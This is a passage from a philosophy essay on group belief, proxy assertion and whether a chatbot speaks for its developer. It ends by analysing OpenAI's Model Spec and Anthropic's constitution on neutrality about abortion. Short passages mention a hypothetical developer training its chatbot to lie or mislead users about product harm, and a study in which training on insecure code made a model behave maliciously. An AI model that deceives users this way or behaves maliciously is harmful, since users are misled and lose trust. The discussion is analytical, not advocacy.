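Pettigrew thinks people's reactions to the example depend too much on what they know about real tobacco companies. He replaces the directors with a public health committee that has misleading evidence about whether smoking causes three diseases. Because so much is at stake, a member counts as believing that smoking doesn't cause a disease only if they are more than 95 percent sure. Each member is 99 percent sure about two of the diseases and 93 percent sure about the third, which is different for each member. None of them can be more than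 93 percent sure that smoking is safe, because that requires being right about all three diseases. But the committee's average for each disease is 97 percent. If it reasons from these averages, it may become more than 95 percent sure that smoking is safe, and Pettigrew thinks it could then honestly say so.

If the committee treats the three diseases as independent, however, it gets 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or a little over 91 percent, which is too low. A yes-or-no vote on the premises passes whether or not the committee treats them as independent, so Pettigrew rejects it as an account of group belief. His own verdict also depends on starting from the premises, because averaging the members' confidence in the conclusion would never give more than 93 percent.

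On Lackey's own account, the Group Agent Account, a group believes that p if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe that p and the bases of their beliefs, added together, are not substantively incoherent. Operative members are the people with the authority to settle the group's view, such as a company's directors. The tobacco company therefore believes that smoking is dangerous, and it lies when it denies this. BP has no belief about its chemicals. The hiring committee that compromised on Adams doesn't believe that Adams is the best candidate, since none of its members does. Lackey treats assertion differently, because a group can authorize someone to speak for it but not to believe for it.

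Some groups give members' opinions different weights, which the percentage of operative members who hold a view doesn't reflect. Broncano-Berrocal describes a group with ten operative members, two of them experts. The group's rules give each expert's opinion five points and everyone else's one point. If the experts believe that p and the other eight believe that p is false, p gets ten points and its denial gets eight. He counts p as the group's view although most operative members reject it.

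Another difficulty is that the same people can run two groups. In Gilbert's example, which Shokri retells, one panel of experts judges both the modern and the classical art in a competition, and might give a painting a prize in one category but not the other. Similarly, a parent company and its subsidiary may have the same directors, and if only the directors' beliefs and the bases for them matter, the two companies could never disagree. Shokri's solution is to look at what most members believe given the considerations that matter to the particular group, and to require that most also believe the others share this belief.

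Lackey's coherence condition is harder to defend. Dunn describes a department that unanimously thinks C is the best person to hire. Half want the department to thrive and think C is the best teacher and researcher. The other half want to destroy the department and think C is the worst. Lackey would deny that the department believes C is the best person to hire, because new evidence about C's teaching would support that view for some members and undermine it for others, and because the two halves couldn't plan together. But the case may show only that the halves mean different things by "best".

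Dunn thinks her reasons would rule out too much. Some national security advisers might think a country is stable mainly because its economy is strong, and others mainly because its politics are calm. These grounds are compatible, but if the economy gets worse, it is just as unclear what should happen to the group's belief.

Pettigrew also uses Lackey's tobacco argument against her. He imagines eleven directors who all believe that tobacco causes cancer. Six think that it contains a harmful chemical A and no B, and the other five think that it contains a harmful chemical B and no A. The company announces that tobacco doesn't cause cancer. This is surely a lie, but Pettigrew argues that on Lackey's account the directors' bases for their belief conflict, so the company has no belief to lie about. Lackey could answer that each director was convinced by the presence of one chemical, not by the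 absence of the other, and that those bases don't conflict. But the example could be changed so that six directors think smoke causes cancer because it is acidic and five because it is alkaline. Their reasons would then contradict each other directly, and the company would still be lying.

On Lackey's view, with or without the coherence condition, a company's stance is a belief only if enough of the people in charge believe it. Otherwise it is only a position, even if the company acts on it faithfully. She therefore disagrees with the functional view about the university that underpays women.

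### How the group arrived at its view

Jeroen de Ridder thinks Gilbert's account can be repaired. In *Group belief reconceived* (2022), he keeps the joint commitment and adds a connection to truth. He considers requiring every operative member to believe the proposition, which would deal with the tobacco company case but give up Gilbert's idea that a group can believe something its members don't. Instead, he requires the operative members each to believe that the procedure they used to form their commitment is reliable, meaning likely to give a true answer.

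The group's members don't have to have thought about whether the procedure is reliable. It is enough that they would say yes if asked and have no reason to think otherwise. But they must consider it reliable on this occasion, with the information that actually went into it. A group that generally trusts voting might not trust a vote it took when its members were drunk.

De Ridder's example of a real group belief comes from a philosophy department deciding whether joining a larger school would help it survive budget cuts. Its members share what they know, correct misunderstandings, score the arguments for and against, and adopt whichever option comes out as more plausible. They all think this is a good way to get the right answer. The tobacco directors knew they had picked their position for the money, so the company didn't believe it. Whether the hiring committee believes Adams is the best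 candidate depends on whether its members thought their compromise was a good way to find the best candidate or only a way to end the argument.

Lackey had argued that no requirement of this kind could work, because wishful thinking and other unreliable processes also produce beliefs. De Ridder's condition allows for this, since the members have to think their procedure is reliable but can be wrong about it.

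Suppose a cleverer tobacco board tries to get around the condition. Its directors have excellent evidence that smoking causes heart disease, but they find a respected academic who doubts it and decide that the company will defer to him. They can truthfully say that he is generally reliable. De Ridder replies that they must also think he is reliable on this question. If they think their own evidence is better, the company does not believe that the danger is doubtful. If they really think he must know something they don't, the company does believe it, even though they set out to deceive people.

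The condition puts pressure on dissenters, because someone who thinks a procedure is likely to give the right answer has a reason to believe the answer it gives. She might still think it went wrong this time through bad luck, or find that she can't believe the result. De Ridder accepts that groups will rarely believe things their members don't. The summative account explains a group's belief by its members' beliefs, but he holds that members usually come to share the belief because the group reached it in a way they trust.

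De Ridder also uses the condition to answer the complaint that groups adopt their views at will. Directors can choose a procedure, but they can't choose to believe that it is reliable, so they can't just decide to have a group belief. If they already know how everyone will vote, they can in a sense choose the outcome by choosing to vote. De Ridder compares this to reading a book about eating animals when you expect it to turn you against the practice, as it did your friends. You can choose to read the book, but you can't then choose what to think.

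He admits that a board, unlike a person, can consider all the evidence and then decline to form a view. He doesn't think this matters much, because if someone learned through meditation to stop beliefs from forming, the beliefs she allowed to form would still be beliefs.

This seems a good answer for a board that relies on an honest vote or an outside test, since the board then cannot choose the result. The directors could choose it by voting for whatever answer they would like, but they are unlikely to think that such a vote is reliable.

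The account deals less well with what a company does after forming its view. A drug company might conclude after a careful review that its pill is safe, then ignore reports of illness for ten years because changing the label would be expensive. De Ridder's condition concerns how the company formed its view, so it seems to count the stance as a belief for as long as the commitment lasts. The functional view would stop counting it as a belief at some point during those ten years, which seems right.

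Lackey's and de Ridder's accounts both require a group to have members whose beliefs count toward what the group believes. The accounts could help someone decide whether a developer believes the positions it has its model state, but not whether the model believes them.

### Different beliefs for different purposes

Each account so far has given one answer for all groups. Broncano-Berrocal calls this monism and contrasts it with pluralism, the view that there are several kinds of group belief. Pluralists have usually matched kinds of belief to kinds of group. List, for example, gives organized groups such as governments and boards "corporate" beliefs. A market or a population has at most "aggregate" beliefs, which summarize what its members think, or "common" beliefs, which all its members hold and know that they share. On this scheme, a company's stance is a belief only if it is the company's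 own attitude, and a survey of its employees wouldn't settle whether it is. Broncano-Berrocal is wary of basing a theory of belief on a classification of groups, because philosophers disagree about how to classify them.

Pettigrew's pluralism depends on what people use the word "believe" for. Someone who says that Russia believed in 1916 that Rasputin was dishonest is summarizing what most Russians thought, so the right test is to count how many thought it. Someone who wants to explain why the university keeps underpaying women needs the functional notion. Someone who wants to hold a company responsible for a false statement may need more than one notion, depending on the remedy. Pettigrew suggests that a fine makes sense when most of the board knew better, because shareholders who lose money will put pressure on the board. If the company's committees and reporting rules had produced the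 true answer and the company then denied it, requiring changes to its policies may make more sense.

This fits the fact that none of the accounts handles every example well. But a company could pick whichever sense of "believe" helps it avoid blame. Pettigrew answers that people generally decide whether someone did wrong by looking at what happened, and then check the definition against that judgment. That is reasonable, but it means that establishing what a company believed may not settle how much it is to blame.

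### One statement under each account

Suppose a company that makes electric heaters announces, "Our heater is safe to leave on overnight." Its three directors had agreed that this is true if the cord won't overheat, the thermostat won't stick and the heater switches itself off when it falls over. Each director doubted a different condition, so every condition passed by two votes to one, and the board adopted the statement although none of the directors believes it. They all think that voting on each condition separately is a good way to combine what they know. However, the company's own office rules tell staff to unplug the heaters at night.

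| Account | Does the company believe the statement? | What would change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | Yes. The directors jointly committed the company to it, although the office rule fits badly with that commitment. | The directors agree to drop it. |
| Rejectionists | No. The company only accepts it. | Nothing, because companies don't have beliefs. |
| List and Pettit | Probably not. The vote produced the judgment, but the company doesn't act on it in its own offices. | The company leaves its own heaters on at night, and would withdraw the statement if fires broke out. |
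| Lackey | No. None of the directors believes it. | Enough directors come to believe it, for compatible reasons. |
| De Ridder | Yes, if each director still thinks the vote was likely to give the right answer and that it went wrong this time by bad luck. | The directors decide that the vote was unreliable, or admit that they voted to help sales. |
| Pettigrew | No, if the question is what the directors think or why the company acts as it does. Yes, if the question is what its procedures produced. | The person asking has a different purpose. |

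## Who speaks when a spokesperson speaks

The accounts of group belief help to decide whether the heater company believes that its heater is safe, but they don't explain how the company can say so. A company can't talk or type, so a person has to produce the words, which then count as the company's statement. On the spokesperson reading, something similar happens when a chatbot states a mandated position.

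### Speaking for someone else

When the Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it. Ludwig's *Proxy Agency* (2017) describes this as proxy agency, in which the act of one person or group counts, under the right conditions, as another's. Speaking through a spokesperson is another example.

In 2017 Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones. Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, answered that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a U.S. citizen, and the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported this as Obama's response. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig explains how a spokesman's words can count as someone else's by comparing the spokesman to a chess piece. The rules of chess specify how a rook moves but not which object is the rook, so two players who have lost a rook can use a bottle cap if they both treat it as one. A spokesman's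 role also depends on other people accepting it, though unlike a bottle cap he must act intentionally to fill it. Obama must authorize Lewis, and the public must accept the practice of speaking through other people and know that Lewis has the job. Lewis's words then commit Obama much as if Obama had said them himself, even if Obama is asleep at the time.

Lewis doesn't have to believe what he says on Obama's behalf. If a president's spokesman issues a denial that the president knows to be false, Ludwig holds the president responsible for the falsehood. The spokesman only has to believe that he is saying what the president wants him to say. Lackey agrees in *Group Assertion* (2017). The head of a philosophy department who tells the university about its hiring plans should give the department's view, whatever she thinks of it, and anyone who wants to challenge it should take it up with the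 department.

Ludwig thinks a group's statement differs a little from Obama's, because he doubts that groups are agents. A chess club can't speak for itself, so its spokesperson isn't doing something the club could have done itself. She announces the members' commitment to treat a claim as fixed when they plan what to do. The club is sincere if its members are jointly committed to acting on the claim, even if none of them believes it. By this standard, the heater company was insincere if its directors never meant to act on their announcement.

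Groups can also make statements without a spokesperson. In Lackey's example, stranded tourists together spell out a call for help in the sand. Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, argues that some group assertions involve neither a spokesperson nor this kind of teamwork. But a developer that speaks through a chatbot would have to be doing something like appointing a spokesperson.

The sociologist Erving Goffman split the ordinary idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator produces the words, the author composes them, and the principal is whoever the words commit to a position. In conversation one person usually fills all three.

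| | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend gives her opinion | The friend | The friend | The friend |
| Kevin Lewis reads a prepared statement | Lewis | Whoever drafted it | Obama |
| A press officer answers an unexpected question | The press officer | The press officer, working from the company's views | The company |
| A phone line plays a recorded message | The machine | Whoever wrote the script | The company |
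| A chatbot gives a mandated position | The chatbot | The chatbot, as its training and instructions lead it to | The developer, if the spokesperson reading is right |

A chatbot composes its own sentences, as a press officer does, but it may not intend anything by them. In that respect it may be more like a phone line.

### When the speaker picks the words

Lackey imagines that Philip Morris hires a spokesperson and tells her that the company's view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. A reporter asks whether smoking causes disease X. Nobody at the company has heard of disease X, but the spokesperson says smoking doesn't cause it. Lackey thinks the company has now asserted this, because its spokesperson was using her authority to speak about the safety of smoking.

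Ludwig is more cautious about improvised answers, attributing their gist to the principal but not their details. When Marie Harf of the State Department said on television that she thought there were "a few stages" to defeating the Islamic State, the administration was committed to a plan in stages, but not to any claim about what Harf thought. The administration could also disown details it hadn't intended, or anything that clearly contradicted what it had told her to convey.

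Lackey's and Ludwig's accounts differ when a spokesperson makes a mistake. Suppose she tells reporters that Philip Morris agrees that smoking causes emphysema, because she wasn't listening at the board meeting. According to Lackey, she is a bad spokesperson, but the company has still made the statement and must retract it. Lackey would call a whistleblower who used the same press conference to expose the company a rogue spokesperson, who speaks only for herself. Ludwig would let the company disavow the careless statement too, since it goes against the spokesperson's instructions.

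Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to be neutral on abortion, and the chatbot tells a user that abortion is murder. If the chatbot is a spokesperson at all, it resembles the careless one more than the whistleblower. Lackey's verdict seems better here, because a developer that could disown every mistake would get the benefit of its chatbot's good answers without having to answer for the bad ones. Ludwig's account limits this somewhat, because he thinks a principal often counts as endorsing what a spokesperson has said if it knows about the statement and could disavow it but doesn't. No developer reads every conversation, but it may learn from complaints that its chatbot keeps taking one side. If it then does nothing for six months, it can't easily say that the chatbot was speaking without authorization.

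### Does a chatbot qualify?

Four conditions come up in this work on spokespeople: someone has authorized the speaker, the statement is within that authority, the audience recognizes the arrangement, and the speaker can also speak for herself.

A developer doesn't authorize a chatbot to speak for it just by releasing the chatbot under its own name. When a user asks for a poem, nobody takes the poem as the developer's opinion. Lackey thinks authority can arise without a formal appointment. In her example, a protester outside a dean's office tells reporters what the crowd is protesting. On the first day she is only giving her own account, but if she keeps doing it and none of the others object, she comes to speak for them. A company that has let a chatbot explain its privacy rules to customers for a year may have authorized it in much the same way.

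Lackey also considers a case in which three committee members each enter some information into an automated system, which combines it and publishes a conclusion that none of them knows about. She says that, strictly speaking, the committee hasn't asserted the conclusion, because nobody intended to convey it, and that the committee could learn something new by reading it. Most of what a chatbot writes is like this. Its developer's staff could learn from it how to descale a kettle, but not that the company wants neutrality on abortion, since they chose that themselves. Authorization is therefore easier to find for mandated positions than for the rest of a chatbot's answers.

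The scope of the authority is harder to establish. A tobacco company's press officer may speak for it about smoking but not about movies. Authority can depend on circumstances as well as topic, as when a hospital lets the night supervisor talk to reporters only while the press office is closed. Chatbots answer questions on almost any topic at any hour, and users can't tell which few positions the developer has chosen. Someone who gets balanced answers about abortion and about whether to buy a cat or a dog can't tell which one the developer cared about.

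A chatbot may also have two principals. If an airline runs its help desk on a developer's model, the airline presumably decides what the chatbot tells passengers about refunds, and the developer may have decided what it says about abortion. Their instructions could conflict. Lackey imagines that she and her husband each hire a lawyer to represent her, neither knowing that the other has done so, and one lawyer says she will settle while the other says she won't. Nobody can determine what she has asserted until someone resolves the conflict. Developers try to resolve conflicts between principals in advance, with rules about whose instructions take priority.

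Ludwig and Lackey disagree about whether the audience has to recognize a spokesperson's authority. Lackey describes a police chief in a deeply sexist town who appoints a woman, Jane, to speak for the department. The townspeople refuse to listen to her. Lackey thinks Jane still speaks for the department, because the chief had the power to appoint her. Ludwig answers that people outside the town matter too, since a much larger community accepts the legal system that gives the chief this power, and laws don't lapse because some people ignore them.

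Ludwig's reply is persuasive about Jane, and it shows why chatbots are a harder case. Everyone involved knows what a police spokesperson is. No settled custom yet treats a chatbot's statement about abortion, or about its own consciousness, as the developer's statement, and many users may never have considered whose it is. If Ludwig is right that the practice needs general acceptance, a developer can't create it alone by deciding that its chatbot speaks for it, or settle the matter alone by putting a disclaimer under the chat window. Courts have their own rules for deciding whose statement it is, and they could reach an answer before any custom forms.

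Ludwig and Lackey both rely on the difference between speaking for an organization and speaking personally, though neither makes the ability to speak personally part of the definition of a spokesperson. In Lackey's example, Philip Morris's spokesperson is speaking as a husband when he tells his wife on vacation that the company ignored evidence about smoking. A spokesperson can also blur the difference deliberately. When a television interviewer asked Sarah Huckabee Sanders whether Trump accepted Obama's denial about the phones, she said that she herself wasn't buying it, then that she couldn't speak for the president on what he believed. Ludwig thinks this invited viewers to take her remark as the administration's view while leaving the administration free to disown it.

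A human spokesperson can give a personal opinion off duty, but a chatbot that writes "personally, I think" is still shaped by the same training and usually by the same instructions. One could compare its answers with and without the system prompt, but removing the prompt doesn't remove the fine-tuning. It is therefore hard to say what distinguishes a chatbot that voices its developer's view from one that has that view, or from one that has no view.

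A chatbot's statements about itself raise a further difficulty. Ludwig observes that a spokesperson's words take their meaning from her own situation, so if Lewis had said "neither I nor any official under me", he would have been talking about himself. When a chatbot says "I am not conscious", "I" doesn't refer to the developer. At most, the developer is stating through the chatbot that the chatbot isn't conscious. In the same way, if an employer tells a new cashier to say "I love working here" to customers, the truth of the statement depends on how the cashier feels, not on the employer's policy.

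### Whether anyone is asserting anything

Some philosophers think that machines already make assertions, since their speech can sound the same as a person's to a listener and inform her just as well. On a stricter view, a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it when its descriptions are wrong. A network trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Fine-tuning for accuracy might give its outputs a descriptive function, but the network would still have nothing that a sanction could take away.

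Sanctions on people work partly because people anticipate them. A witness, for example, is careful because she doesn't want to be caught out. Developers retrain models after complaints, and this could be called a sanction, but it is more like repairing a thermostat unless the model takes some account of the prospect of retraining. The fact that a model has been retrained doesn't show that it anticipates this.

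Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They argue that asserting something is an action for which the speaker is answerable, so only moral agents can do it. If nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, nobody can hold it responsible for the accuracy of what it writes. On their view, a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them.

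Ludwig and Lackey both assume that a proxy intends to convey something, so a chatbot without intentions would not fit their accounts of proxy assertion, even if it seems to speak for the company that designs or deploys it. It would be more like a letter than a press officer, except that nobody at the company wrote the letter. The proxy account could be extended by treating the developer's choice of content as the relevant intention and the chatbot as an elaborate way of carrying it out. This works for a mandated position, but not for the claim about the kettle, which no one at the company had in mind. Sparrow et al. also warn that people may end up responsible for claims they never asserted, as would happen under a rule that assigned every sentence to the developer.

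Where the extension works, we can tell whether a developer is lying to people or misleading them through its chatbot without examining the model's inner workings, though we do need to know what the developer believed. Suppose a developer knows that its product harms some users and trains its chatbot to answer that the product harms nobody. The developer is then lying through the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot believes anything. If it instead trains the chatbot to say truthfully that most users report no problems, knowing that people will conclude the product is safe, it is misleading them without strictly lying.

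### Accepting a position for someone else

Besides speaking through its model, a developer might be able to accept a position on the model's behalf, so that the model counts as holding it. Lackey thinks nobody can believe something on another's behalf, which suggests that a developer can't do this. She thinks nobody can want something on another's behalf either. If someone asks her where she wants to have dinner and she answers "wherever my daughter wants to go", she is letting her daughter choose the restaurant, but her daughter's desires don't become hers.

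Acceptance may transfer between people more easily than belief, because it is a policy and people make policies for others. But Gilbert and Pilchman allow this only with special authorization, and the members bound by their leader's view on eating meat had authorized the leader beforehand. A model makes no earlier agreement with its developer because it does not exist before training, and any agreement a trained model expresses is a product of the training.

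One could argue that authority to speak for others doesn't always have to be granted. Lackey leaves open whether parents have a basic moral authority to speak for very young children, and she thinks people can even acquire real authority to speak for others through coercion. But a developer with such authority would be speaking for the model, whereas on the spokesperson reading the model speaks for the developer. The developer's authority also wouldn't show that the model accepted anything. Parents may promise at a baptism that their baby will be raised in a religion, but the baby doesn't yet hold any of its doctrines. If the child later reasons from those doctrines, she does so herself, though her parents brought it about.

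A developer can't accept neutrality on abortion for its model, but it may be able to train a model that uses neutrality as a premise, for instance when it grades essays. It is unclear whether this should count as acceptance, because the developer chose the policy and the model carries it out. A position in a system prompt is a better candidate for acceptance, because the model may reason from it only while the instruction is in place. Similarly, a lawyer whose firm assigns her a client doesn't choose the premise that the client is innocent, but she works from it until the case is over.

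### Which thing would be the speaker

It is also unclear what "the model" refers to in these comparisons. One reason to think it means the network, the large set of numbers that training adjusts, is that fine-tuning stores the developer's positions there. But a single network can run thousands of conversations at once, and it can produce arguments against abortion for a student's practice debate and arguments for it in someone else's novel. If every sentence it produced were its own statement, it would constantly contradict itself.

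The speaker might also be the single conversation. Each conversation has its own instructions and history, and a user can reasonably object if the chatbot denies what it said ten minutes earlier, as Karen could object to Joe. But a conversation may last for five minutes, and the developer chose the chatbot's positions before the conversation began. If each conversation is a separate speaker, a company has a new spokesperson for every customer, whose role ends when the conversation does.

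The remaining candidate is the character that training produces, such as the polite assistant that users think of as ChatGPT. Some researchers think that a network learns from its original training text to write as many kinds of author, and that fine-tuning then mostly selects and adjusts one of them. One experiment supports this view. After researchers trained a model to use outdated bird names, it began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. Supporters also cite the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave maliciously in general, but this evidence is less clear. A critic objected that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory would have fit the opposite result just as well. Further training that rewards a model for completing tasks may also move it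 away from any author in the original text.

If the character is the speaker, neutrality on abortion is one of its traits, much as discretion is a trait of a fictional butler. The debate speech and the novel then cause no difficulty, because other characters are speaking there. But the developer's role becomes harder to describe. A novelist doesn't assert what her butler says, but a cereal company does assert what the cartoon bear in its advertisement says about vitamins. The company probably doesn't assert that the bear loves mornings. A chatbot's character is closer to the bear when it talks about its developer's products, but it also gives legal and medical information, and people rely on it as they wouldn't rely on a cartoon.

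A chatbot also differs from a press officer because its developer shapes the speaker as well as what it says. A press officer had opinions before the company hired her, and she can disagree in private or resign. Fine-tuning can produce the character and its positions together, so there may be no earlier opinion for a position to conflict with. This doesn't by itself show that the position isn't the model's own, since children's beliefs are their own even though parents and schools shape them. But when a press officer says she personally believes the company's claim, she gives some evidence that an independent person finds it convincing. A chatbot that calls its developer's position reasonable gives almost no such evidence, because its developer may have trained it to say that too.

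## What the developers' documents say

A chatbot's endorsement of a position is weak evidence about whose position it is. The developer's explanation of why it set the position is more useful, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. Even where a model doesn't follow such a document, the document can show whether the developer means a position to be the developer's own, the model's or nobody's.

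### OpenAI's goals and the model's

OpenAI (2025) begins the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec with three goals: putting useful models in people's hands, preventing serious harm, and keeping its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI has revised the text at least twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. It mentions no change to the neutrality rule in its summaries of those revisions.

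The goal of keeping a license to operate suggests a motive for neutrality on abortion, since a chatbot that took a side would anger many customers. If that is the reason, the rule resembles the union's claim about what the employer can afford, which the union adopted because it was useful. But OpenAI's stated reason is that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, and that an assistant should help humanity without shaping it.

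Both reasons may be real, and a company would naturally publish the more admirable one. In a country where nearly everyone agreed about abortion, only the argument from autonomy would support neutrality, because neutrality would annoy customers without protecting anyone's reputation.

OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from companies that build on the model and from users. OpenAI says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

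A rule called "No other objectives" forbids the model to seek revenue for OpenAI, preserve itself or enforce morality, except purely as a means of following its instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the approved answer is that the free plan may be enough. The model isn't completely separated from OpenAI's broader goals, because it should consider them when a rule is unclear, though it shouldn't act on them directly.

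This is a problem for the view that the model itself accepts its developer-set positions. On Wray's account, a group accepts a view because doing so serves the group's goals. OpenAI may accept neutrality in this way, but it tries to give the model the neutrality without the goals behind it. A lawyer who accepts her client's innocence at least wants to win the case, while the only comparable aim OpenAI leaves the model is to follow its instructions. An employee can follow a policy just because it is the policy, but it's doubtful that she then accepts anything beyond "this is what I'm supposed to say".

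The way OpenAI writes the Spec also shows what its staff are agreeing about. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, and OpenAI reports that they can often reach real consensus once they write down the tradeoffs precisely enough. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), about 1,000 people outside this process also reviewed proposed rules and model behavior in pilot studies, which led to some changes. OpenAI acknowledged that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

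People who think abortion is murder and people who think it is a right could both approve the sentence telling the model not to take a side. On Gilbert's account, they would have committed the company to a view about how assistants should behave. On Lackey's account, the company would believe that view if enough of the people in charge did and their reasons were compatible. Neither account implies that OpenAI has a belief about abortion itself.

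### What the neutrality rule covers

Under the rule, which OpenAI titles "Assume an objective point of view", the model should favor the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should state plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It should also avoid false neutrality. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the approved answer is "Yes, of course they should!"

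OpenAI's division of moral questions into open and settled ones is itself a moral judgment, so OpenAI isn't neutral about morality in general. A person who thinks abortion is killing may feel that OpenAI has taken a side by treating it as an open question, like taxes, rather than a settled one, like slavery. OpenAI concedes that the principle may be controversial because the model may stay neutral on things that some people consider wrong. It also says that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is a kind of agenda, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. For that reason, it has the model describe the arguments on abortion instead of declining the subject.

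An explicit instruction can override the neutral default. In OpenAI's example, a company that builds on its model tells it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the approved reply begins with "No" and argues that the policy contradicts itself. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. The rule is stricter in ChatGPT, where outside companies' customizations must not introduce biases that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

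In the affirmative action example, OpenAI clearly isn't taking a position. If the chatbot speaks for anyone, it speaks for the company that wrote the instruction, and even that company may only want a debating partner for its customers. Another company could use the same network on the same day to argue the opposite, and nobody would conclude that OpenAI had changed its mind.

OpenAI also tries to keep the model's choices from counting as OpenAI's own views. When a user presses the model to pick a side, the model should remind the user that its response doesn't necessarily reflect "its developer's point of view". In the Spec, "developer" usually means a company that builds on the model, but OpenAI sometimes fills that role in its own products. On Ludwig's account, a principal can disown a statement that goes beyond what its spokesperson was told to convey, and this reminder is a way of disowning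 the statement in advance. In the example that follows, the user says he will be punished unless the model chooses, and the model says it is flipping an imaginary coin and gets "YES". Oddly, this approved reply doesn't include the reminder.

If a user asks for a critique of OpenAI's decision not to release all its models openly, OpenAI wants the model to write it, and it counts a reply that the model can't criticize its maker as a violation. A press officer would hardly write an attack on her employer because a stranger asked, or decide the company's view by flipping a coin. So OpenAI doesn't treat the assistant as its spokesperson in general. The spokesperson reading can apply only to the few statements whose content OpenAI chose.

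The Spec compares the assistant to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual. The manual helps her answer questions, but she shouldn't show it to customers or mention that it exists. OpenAI uses this comparison to explain why the model should keep private instructions private. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent agrees with the manual or whose view she gives when she repeats it, so the comparison isn't clear support for the narrower reading. Elsewhere OpenAI compares the assistant to a "conscientious employee", who may politely push back when a request conflicts with established principles. That employee has some judgment of her own, so the two comparisons suggest different answers to whose view the assistant gives, but OpenAI wasn't addressing that question in either place.

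### OpenAI's neutrality and the six contrasts

The six contrasts between belief and acceptance can be applied to OpenAI's attitude toward a specific proposition. The most plausible candidate is that an assistant should, by default, not take sides on contested moral questions. For each contrast, the table shows what OpenAI's documents reveal about its attitude to this proposition.

| Contrast | Evidence in OpenAI's documents | Closer to |
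|---|---|---|
| Relation to the will | OpenAI adopted the rule by decision and can change it in the next revision. | Acceptance |
| Aim | OpenAI wants to respect users' judgment and make the model predictable, and perhaps to protect its reputation. | Mostly acceptance |
| What shapes it | OpenAI revises its rules in response to public feedback, problems in testing, policy changes and new products. | Unclear |
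| Integration with other views | OpenAI wants its rules to be fully consistent with one another. | Belief |
| Context | The rule holds until a user or a company building on the model gives an explicit instruction. | Acceptance, at first sight |
| Degrees | The rule has a rank that determines who can override it, but no degree of confidence. | Acceptance |

The row about context is weaker evidence than it looks. The model answers differently in different products, but OpenAI's view that neutrality is the right default could stay the same. Similarly, a teacher may believe that students should normally choose their own essay topics, and still believe it when she assigns one at a parent's request.

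"Feedback" covers different things, so it is unclear what shapes the rule. OpenAI can learn something about whether its rule works from users who report that supposedly balanced answers favor one side, and something about what users will pay for from those who find balanced answers boring. A company that responded only to the second kind of complaint would be treating neutrality as a means to an end, but the documents don't show how OpenAI weighs the two.

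Integration is the most belief-like row, but OpenAI asks only that its rules be consistent with each other and with the behavior it intends for the model. The neutrality rule applies to assistants, not companies, so OpenAI wouldn't be contradicting itself if it campaigned for a tax while its chatbot described both sides.

On balance the table favors acceptance, as a rejectionist would expect, but a law firm's dress code would get almost the same results. The firm chose the code, which serves the firm's purposes, applies at the office and is either in force or not. The partners may still sincerely believe that clients trust lawyers in suits. The contrasts show that the neutrality rule is a policy, as any rule is. They don't settle whether OpenAI believes the claim it makes to defend the rule.

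List and Pettit's functional view suggests a way to test whether OpenAI believes its argument from autonomy. Suppose good studies showed that people who got balanced answers became less able to form their own opinions, perhaps because they gave up on difficult questions. If OpenAI believes the argument, it should then reconsider the rule. If it kept the rule and changed only the argument, that would suggest that autonomy was never an important reason for the rule.

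### Whether the model is supposed to have a view

OpenAI might hold the proposition discussed so far, but it is less clear that neutrality gives the model a proposition to hold. OpenAI gives two approved answers to a user who asks the model, without any special instruction, whether it believes in affirmative action. One is "I don't have any opinions on that". The other begins "Hmm, I believe that it's a complex topic" and describes both sides.

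The model denies having an attitude in the first answer but expresses one in the second, though only toward the claim that the topic is complex. If OpenAI were trying to give the model a particular belief or premise, it should care which answer the model gives. Since it accepts either, it seems to care about the effect on the conversation, which favors the speech-rule reading. Elsewhere OpenAI states that the assistant has no personal opinions, but adds that it may say it "loves humanity" if someone asks about its feelings.

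The Spec also allows statements that plainly don't express the model's view, if it has one. Suppose a company builds a chatbot called Fred on OpenAI's GPT-4, doesn't want its customers to know, and tells the chatbot to say it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4. The Spec approves the answer "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI warns that misleading people this way may violate its usage policies, but it wants the model to comply without trying to enforce honesty itself. "I'm not sure" sounds like a report of Fred's state of mind, but Fred says it because the company told it to.

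In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side of deep disagreements and so keeps some opinions private. Anthropic says that by default Claude shouldn't volunteer its opinions on divisive political questions. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as on the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people won't like it.

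Anthropic also lets Claude politely decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one, whereas OpenAI's approved answer was that the model has no opinion. So in Anthropic's version, neutrality is a rule about speech, and the model may still hold a belief. Similarly, a judge who won't discuss abortion at a dinner party may have thought about it for years, and the other guests can't infer her conclusion from her silence. Her silence also differs from acceptance, because she doesn't use "both sides are equally right" as a premise.

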